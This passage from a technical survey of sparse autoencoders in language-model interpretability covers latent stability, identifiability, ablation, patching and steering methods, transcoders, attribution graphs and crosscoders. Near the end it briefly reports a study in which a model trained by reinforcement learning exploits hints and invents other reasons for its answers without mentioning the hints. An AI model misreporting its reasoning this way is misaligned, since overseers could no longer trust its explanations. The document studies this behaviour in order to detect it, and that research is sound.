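For users who can't train many dictionaries, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from just one. On Pythia-70M, a simple classifier using six statistics could pick the stable latent from a pair of one stable and one unstable latent 87 per cent of the time. The best single statistic was how similar a latent's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

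Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. This suggests that latents in crowded regions don't match just because they have more chances of a false match. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit that model, so users should try it on a few repeat runs of their own before relying on it.

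A latent should also activate again when someone rewords the input. In paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues, the TopK latents with scores closest to the cutoff disappeared 94 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest above it. Training the SAE to rank the original input's active latents above their competitors on paraphrases raised the consistency of rare latents by about 9 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

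### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

A latent that fails to reappear in a repeat run may be noise, or it may be one of several equally good ways of describing something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that supports the second explanation. The subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents, meaning all the directions that combining them can produce, closely matches those from other runs. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did find the plane.

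In such a case, deleting one latent would remove an arbitrary slice of the subspace, so a researcher could try deleting the whole subspace instead. This would work if the subspace were a plane. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents have about 60 per cent as many effective dimensions as the activation, so deleting their subspace would remove far more than one component. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their account may not explain every unstable latent.

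### Identifiability

These experiments raise the question of whether an SAE's training problem has a single answer at all. In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data determines its parameters. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt this idea. Suppose two training runs give dictionaries $D$ and $D'$, and latent values $z(x)$ and $z'(x)$ for an activation $x$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, given unlimited data,

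$$\lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \varepsilon_D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert z(x) - \Pi z'(x) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_z$$

where $\Pi$ only reorders latents and flips signs, and the two errors $\varepsilon$ are small. The first condition requires both runs to find the same directions, and the second requires them to use those directions on the same inputs.

A dictionary can sometimes rebuild the same activation exactly from two equally small sets of latents that have none in common. For example, suppose a dictionary has four directions in a plane, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the activation is $x = (1, 1)$. The latents at 0 and 90 degrees rebuild it exactly, each with a value of 1. So do the latents at 30 and 60 degrees, each with a value of about 0.73. The reconstruction error used to train a TopK SAE is zero for both pairs. The L1 penalty is lower for the second pair, since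 its values add up to 1.46 instead of 2, which may be one reason why SAEs trained with L1 are more stable.

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of ambiguity. They rule it out by borrowing a condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

Under this condition, multiplying by the dictionary roughly preserves the length of any sparse list of values $z$. In the example, the difference between the two descriptions is $(1, -0.73, -0.73, 1)$, which has a squared length of about 3.1. The dictionary turns this difference into zero, so the condition fails for every $\delta$ below 1. Checking all combinations of latents would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues check only those that occur in the data. They prove that two runs must nearly agree if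 the condition holds for those combinations, reconstruction is accurate, and the latents occur in varied enough combinations.

They then changed the TopK design in three ways: they allowed negative latent values, added a penalty for breaking the condition, and used an encoder that refines its answer over several steps. On artificial data, two ordinary TopK runs shared 11 per cent of their active latents on a typical input, and two runs with all three changes shared over 99 per cent. On activations from Pythia-160M the results were much less tidy:

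| Design | Average cosine between matched directions | Active latents shared on an input |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative values allowed | 0.87 | 63% |
| Negative values and penalty | 0.86 | 53% |
| All three changes | 0.80 | 38% |

The simplest change worked best. The full version had the most accurate reconstructions, but its runs agreed with each other least, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Comparing dictionaries alone can be misleading, because two runs in the TopK row had fairly similar directions but still used mostly different latents on the same input. Two researchers who ablated "the same" latent in these dictionaries would often intervene on different inputs.

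Ghosh and colleagues set out conditions for runs on different amounts of data to agree. The runs need the same objective, enough data, a unique best solution, and training that gets close to it. More data helps with some of these conditions, but it can't make the best solution unique.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, further training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

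Even a perfectly identifiable SAE could misrepresent the network. For example, if Dorrell's analysis is right, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty would break up hierarchies in every run. Identifiability is still necessary because it makes a result repeatable, and a result must be repeatable before anyone can find out whether it is true.

### A checklist

Running the three frozen baselines and two more seeds at Korznikov and colleagues' settings would add about 60 hours on a single GPU. Korznikov and colleagues recommend giving every baseline the same data and settings as the real SAE, and judging the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each score. A latent that passes every check below may still have no effect on the model's behaviour, so experiments have to test that afterwards.

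| Check | Sign of failure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Train the planned design on artificial data with rare and hierarchical features | It recovers only the common features | A missing latent is not evidence that the network lacks the feature. Change the design or settings before searching for rare components. |
| Compute the score behind the claim for all three frozen baselines | A baseline scores as well, allowing for noise | The score can't support the claim. If only the soft-frozen decoder keeps up, the latent may be a mixture of a feature and a random direction. |
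| Train the same SAE on a randomised copy of the network | A latent with a similar label appears | The latent probably reflects the text or the architecture, not something the network learned. |
| Train with at least two more seeds and match both encoder and decoder vectors | The latent has no close match | Don't treat it as a unit of the network. Test whether a group of latents, or the effect of an intervention, reappears instead. |
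| Compare when matched latents fire | Their directions agree but they fire on different inputs | The latent's silence says little about context. Use a probe to find out where the feature is present. |
| Reword the inputs | The latent stops firing although the meaning is the same | The latent may be near the cutoff or respond to wording. Its on-off pattern is not evidence of a component that depends on the situation. |

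## Testing whether a feature changes behaviour

Shards influence behaviour, so testing whether a latent is part of a shard requires changing the latent and checking whether the network acts differently. Researchers usually remove the latent's contribution (ablation), replace its value with one from another input (patching), or push the activation along the latent's direction (steering).

### Tracking a concept without using it

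Activations can contain information that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, $u$ and $v$. On ordinary text, $u$ is 1 if the text mentions juice and 0 otherwise, while $v$ is always 0. The next layer uses only $v$. A latent that points along $u$ detects juice perfectly, but removing it doesn't change the network's behaviour.

Shi and colleagues describe a case in which Bal (2026) compared a published dictionary for GPT-2 small with probe directions for 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a latent pointing in a similar direction to the probe, and one of those 7 latents had no causal effect.

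Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured tracking and influence separately in Gemma 2 models. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if the model turned it straight into a prediction. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest triggers that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the words "In my experience," and amplified the latent. They then took the listed token that the model ranked highest and computed

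$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in $P$ caused by the amplification.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, latents mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it had no effect at low strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Steering with a latent in layer 22 that had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

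Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures but may still be useful. The output score only detects whether a latent promotes particular tokens, so it could miss one that affects a plan or a choice of strategy.

### Ablation, patching and steering

All three interventions can use the same procedure, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out for steering. Run the model up to the chosen layer, encode the activation $x$, and save the reconstruction error. Then set latent $i$ to a new value $\alpha$, decode, add the error back, and let the rest of the model run. Because the decoder is linear, all this amounts to

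$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's original value and $d_i$ its direction.

Researchers ablate a latent by setting $\alpha = 0$ wherever it fires, then measure how much the target behaviour weakens. If the latent's value was 3 and its direction has length 1, the activation moves by 3, so the simplest control moves it by 3 in a random direction. This control is weak because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction the network reads. A stricter control ablates other latents active on the same tokens, as Chanin and colleagues did in their spelling experiments. Another removes an equal amount along a supervised direction, fitted to labelled examples. The side effects to measure are changes in loss on ordinary text and in related behaviours that the ablation should leave intact.

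Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a story with juice and the same story with milk. Run both, then rerun the juice story with $\alpha$ set to the latent's value in the milk story. If $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular next word, the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{juice}}}{m_{\text{milk}} - m_{\text{juice}}}$$

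A value of 1 means this latent alone accounts for the whole difference. The controls are a random edit of equal size, a patch of the same coordinate along a supervised direction, and a patch from another juice story, which should change nothing. Anything the two stories share, such as who is drinking, should also stay the same.

Researchers steer a network by setting $\alpha$ well above the latent's usual value and generating text. The results depend heavily on the strength, so researchers should choose it on one set of prompts and report results on another. The controls are again a random direction and a supervised one, each at several strengths. Side effects include lost fluency, failure to follow instructions and changes in unrelated topics. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but ablation or patching is needed to show that the network normally relies on it.

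The simplest supervised direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Running this direction through an SAE does not reliably find the matching latents. According to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, such vectors lie outside the range of inputs SAEs are designed for. They can also have meaningful negative components, which ordinary latents can't represent.

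### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such states are common across many kinds of intervention, and mentions patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

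Shi and colleagues describe work by Cassano and colleagues (2026), who tested published methods for erasing a concept from an image generator's output by multiplying the concept's latents by negative numbers. At typical strengths, between 45 and 100 per cent of the edited activations had sizes outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. Between 43 and 61 per cent of the images had visible defects, compared with 1 or 2 per cent from the unedited generators. For one method, Cassano and colleagues then used the latents only to detect which parts of the image contained the concept, and replaced those parts. The share of images with defects fell from 57 to 16 per cent, so the latents had located the concept well enough and the multiplication had caused most of the defects.

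This problem can occur even when an edit keeps a latent within its usual values. In the layer with $u$ and $v$, let $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ be the direction halfway between them. Text about juice gives the activation $(1, 0)$, whose coordinate along $d$ is 0.71, and other text gives $(0, 0)$. Patching the juice value into other text produces $(0.5, 0.5)$. The next layer now receives $v = 0.5$, although $v$ is never active on real text, so the edit switches on a dormant pathway and changes the output. This change misleadingly suggests that the network uses $d$ to represent juice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this illusion and that other researchers dispute how often it occurs in practice.

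A partial safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited activation $a$ is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to normal activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

The library flags edits whose distance $D$ is above 2, and treats a flagged edit as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two inputs. This cutoff can flag ordinary activations, because their distance in $n$ dimensions is typically about $\sqrt n$. It would be safer to set the cutoff from the distances of unedited activations. A large effect from an unusual activation could also be genuine, so it is worth trying a smaller edit before discarding a flagged result.

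### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later parts of the network may compensate for the change. Suppose part A contributes 1 to the output, and a later part B contributes whatever is needed to bring the total up to 0.9. Normally B contributes nothing, because A already exceeds 0.9. If a researcher ablates A, B contributes 0.9 and the output falls by only 0.1. If the researcher also holds B at its original value of 0, the output falls by 1.

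Both numbers are correct. The fall of 1 measures how much A was contributing, and the fall of 0.1 measures how much the network loses without it. A researcher studying a shard would want both. If a network still goes for the juice after an ablation, it may never have used the ablated part, or a second part may have taken over. To help tell these cases apart, researchers can record which later components change after the ablation, and can ablate the suspected backup as well.

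### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early comparison of steering methods. It used 500 concepts from lists of SAE labels for each of four layers in Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. In the detection test, methods had to distinguish new texts containing the concept from texts without it, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method was used to steer its answers towards the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

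AUROC, the detection score below, is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
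| SAE, latent chosen by detection on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, but it is the wrong standard for judging a search for components, because a model that follows instructions will mention a concept such as baseball when asked to. Difference in means is a fairer baseline, and it beat the SAE latents in 59 per cent of comparisons. The table also shows that detecting a concept well has little to do with steering well. Choosing latents by detection raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE latents.

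AxBench has weaknesses that may have lowered the SAEs' scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels are biased towards individual words and are sometimes poor, so when a latent failed to produce a concept, it may never have represented that concept. A method that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

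Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied detection in more depth in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained classifiers, called SAE probes, on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. When they selected whichever method did best on validation data, adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, when some labels were wrong, or when the test data was unlike the training data.

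SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each latent's highest value over the whole text, that share rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs kept weakening under stronger comparisons, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

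One failure was traced to a single latent that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent did not fire on the French phrase.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to safety work. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new data. Probes using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the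 new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap.

Some of the information was missing from the dictionary, since linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activation. Smith and colleagues were unsure what else explained the result. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. These results, along with others from early 2025, led the team to deprioritise basic SAE research, although they still expected SAEs to help explore puzzling behaviour.

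### Choosing better latents to steer

The most direct reply to AxBench is that its steering test used the wrong latents. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, close to some of the supervised methods. In a separate test, removing latents at random gave no significant improvement.

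Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own SAEs scored well above those figures without the filter, possibly because the instructions differed or the judge was unstable. The filter also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the published scores for supervised methods cover all 500 concepts. The experiment shows that some latents steer well and that researchers can identify them with little compute, but not that an SAE has a good latent for any given concept.

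Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled SAE latents by matching them to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches in each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA models, but still below prompting. Prompting scores rose too, so the improvement came partly from easier concepts. But the SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for the concept's presence, which depends most on having the right label. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference, so accurate labels seem to explain most of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

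Work from the second half of 2026 suggests that selecting latents is still difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so the method adds them to the selection, on the theory that the dictionary has split one feature among them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tries to predict from geometry which latents will steer. It starts with latents that distinguish a task from neutral text and discards those with almost no effect on the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 per cent of the remaining latents at layer 20 and 46 per cent at layer 36 still failed to respond within the tested range of strengths. Late layers can therefore be hard to steer with even though, as Arad and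 colleagues found, they may contain more latents that promote particular words.

### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In AxBench and the probing studies, a researcher names a concept and the method has to detect or produce it. Labelled examples are then easy to get, and a supervised method should do better. SAEs should be more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Peng and colleagues cite successes on both problems.

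The distinction is sensible, and a search for shards falls on the discovery side. The evidence that SAEs are better at discovery than the alternatives is weaker. Smith and colleagues used a latent to discover that only their harmless examples contained questions, and doubted that they would have noticed otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but later found that ordinary logistic regression revealed them too. They could also tell what a probe had learned by running it on ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

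A latent that suggests a concept still needs a causal test. A researcher can collect examples of the concept and fit a supervised direction to them. If that direction changes the model's behaviour more cleanly than the latent does, the latent was a useful clue but is not the best description of the component.

### Large effects with small side effects

A separable component needs a large effect on its own function and a small effect on everything else, and a steering score can't establish both. Suppose one latent gets AxBench ratings of 2 for the concept, 1 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 1, 2 and 2. Both get an overall score of 1.5, the harmonic mean of their ratings, although the first has a strong effect and impairs instruction following, while the second has a weak effect and doesn't. Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering made every method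 worse at following instructions, so the result depends on the steering strength chosen.

A better comparison would fix the size of the intended effect. A researcher could find the strength at which each direction halves the target behaviour, then compare how much other behaviours change. A latent that halves juice-seeking and barely affects anything else would be good evidence of a separable component, especially if a supervised direction with the same effect changed other behaviours more. The AxBench results and the replies to them don't include this comparison. The standard editing scores don't establish separability either, since Korznikov and colleagues matched trained dictionaries' performance on one of them using directions held close to random.

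Shi and colleagues describe an experiment outside language models that comes closer. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) worked with a model of clinical recordings and ranked its latents by how well they aligned with a target concept, such as whether a recording is abnormal. They set a growing share of the latents to values typical of another group of recordings, while fixed probes measured the target and other concepts. Their score adds up the gap between target and off-target effects as the share grows, then subtracts the gap that randomly chosen latents would produce. The researchers could steer some concepts selectively. Others were present but entangled, such as the patient's age and signs of disease, and the researchers could not suppress either of these without affecting the other. Because the probes read the edited activations, the experiment measures what the model represents and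 not how it behaves. A test for shards would have to measure behaviour just as selectively and allow for two tendencies being as entangled as age and disease were here.

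## Decomposing the computation between layers

An intervention can show that a latent affects behaviour without showing the steps in between. Those steps matter because shards are supposed to be computations. Training one SAE before a layer and another after it doesn't reveal the steps.

The strength of the connection between an SAE latent before an MLP and one after it changes from input to input, because an SAE direction usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that is active before an MLP. If patching it changes a latent after the MLP, the two are connected on that input. But English surnames might also activate the later latent, and the Polish surname latent might have no effect on it on other inputs.

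### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for the MLP. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as those of the original SAE. But where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and produces a prediction $\hat y$ of the MLP's output, so its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The encoder and decoder vectors of an SAE latent both describe the same activation. A transcoder latent is more like a rule, because its encoder vector detects something in the MLP's input and its decoder vector is what the latent adds to the output in response.

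If latent $i$ is in an earlier layer and latent $j$ in a later one, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$'s score on the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, latent $i$ adds 1.5 to $j$'s score whenever its own value is 3, whatever the text is about. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied encoder vectors by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were fragments such as "owsky" and "kowski", which identified it as a detector of Polish surnames without any example text.

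Transcoder latents are about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from each, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear path from the transcoder's input to its output, and reports a better trade-off than SAEs between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions.

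### A stand-in for the whole network

Researchers can train a separate transcoder for every MLP, but networks often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and each transcoder then learns its own copy. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of seven latents on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", all of them for Copenhagen. They preferred a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, in which a latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

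$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the values of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model and a CLT with 10 million latents, the replacement model had the same top prediction as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The result is good for something so sparse, but the replacement still reproduces the original's behaviour poorly.

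To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model by holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model and adding the error $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ back at every layer and token. This local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The match is no evidence that the CLT is right, because adding back the errors would produce it even if the CLT were useless and the errors contained everything.

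An attribution graph shows how this corrected model reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times a weight. With attention and normalisation fixed, the edges into a latent add up to its score. Suppose a "Texas" latent has a score of 2, of which 1.2 comes from "Dallas" latents, 0.5 from latents for "state" and 0.3 from errors. The errors' 15 per cent share is unexplained and can't be traced further back, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

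The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it and then group similar latents by hand. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Before pruning, on one representative prompt, they could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 37 per cent with per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error nodes. A more lenient score, which counts partial explanations, was 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders.

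### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a CLT with 30 million latents. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

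In the graph, latents for Dallas promote latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" promote latents for naming a capital. Both groups then promote latents for saying "Austin". The Dallas latents also connect directly to the Austin latents, forming a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

This is a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself, setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "name a capital" group largely unchanged. Haiku then answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

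The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This result is the most convincing part of the test, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced it.

The interventions have limits. They use negative values, which are outside a latent's normal range, and some swaps involving places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention. The procedure also guarantees some of the changes in other latents, because it holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

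"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring latents, reports that these groups reproduced many of the original findings.

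### Comparing a model before and after training

A shard has to originate in reinforcement, which no study of a single finished network can establish. Researchers can compare the network before and after training instead, and one tool for this is the crosscoder. It is a dictionary trained on two models' activations at once. Each latent $j$ has a single value $f_j$ on a given text but a separate decoder vector for each model:

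$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual L1 penalty can make a feature shared by the base and chat models look as if it belongs to only one of them. So when a latent's base vector has shrunk to zero but its chat vector has not, it is often wrong to conclude that chat training created the feature.

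An extreme form of shrinkage can make a latent look new in the chat model when training only amplified a feature the base model already had. The penalty for a latent is $\lambda f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. As with an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$, leaving 0.9 in the chat model and 0 in the base model.

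The other way is for the crosscoder to learn two latents for one feature, one for each model. If both fire on the same inputs, their combined penalty equals that of a single shared latent, so the loss does not penalize the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

They detect both problems by checking how well a supposedly new latent explains the base model. They find the scalar $\beta^{\text{base}}$ by which to multiply $f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$ to best fit the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the base value by the chat value. In the example above the ratio is 0.1, which correctly shows that the base model has the feature at a tenth of the strength. To tell the two problems apart, they fit the reconstruction error and the reconstruction separately, since shrinkage leaves the feature in the error and a split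 leaves it in the reconstruction.

An L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B assigned 3,176 latents to the chat model alone, but most of them had one of these faults. BatchTopK largely fixes them because it puts no direct penalty on the size of decoder vectors and limits how many latents can be active, so a split latent takes up two places instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer latents that appeared specific to the chat model but more that really were, including some for false information, personal questions and different grounds for refusing a request.

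Those latents may still not come from reward, because chat training usually combines imitation of examples with reinforcement. A search for shards should compare versions of the model saved just before and just after the reinforcement stage.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare computations instead of activations. They keep the reasoning model's attention layers, replace its MLPs with the base model's, and train a transcoder beside each MLP to supply the difference. Representing this difference takes 0.1 to 10 active latents per token, far fewer than the 20 to 200 a full transcoder typically needs. They applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. A language model classified only about 9 per cent of the latents as related to reasoning and most as responding to ordinary language or technical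 content.

Hu and colleagues traced the model's use of hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Removing them cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the real reasoning model also shortened its responses and reduced accuracy only slightly. This is good evidence for a separable component made up of a large group of latents. It isn't evidence about reinforcement learning, because this model was trained to imitate 800,000 samples from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The adapters also can't be used to tell a new computation from an old one whose output has been slightly rotated or rescaled.

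In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The trained model was right 98 per cent of the time with hints and 38 per cent without, and it never mentioned the hints. They used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) trained on the original model to detect anomalies in the altered one, which avoids training a new dictionary after every change.

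### Attention and inactive latents

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Such a graph would also leave out a shard that worked by directing attention towards juice.

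The graphs also omit latents that are inactive because something suppressed them. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are active by default and which familiar names suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan involves knowing that these latents would otherwise have been active. Competing shards would pose the same problem, because the losing shard might not appear at all. Ameisen and colleagues found suppressed latents by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one with a famous name and one with an invented name, but this requires some idea of what to look for.

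### The right output by a different route

A stand-in can also predict every layer's output correctly by a method that the network doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. A transcoder normally learns the right solution, with one latent for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side. Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learned a special latent for it, of the form

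$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - b)$$

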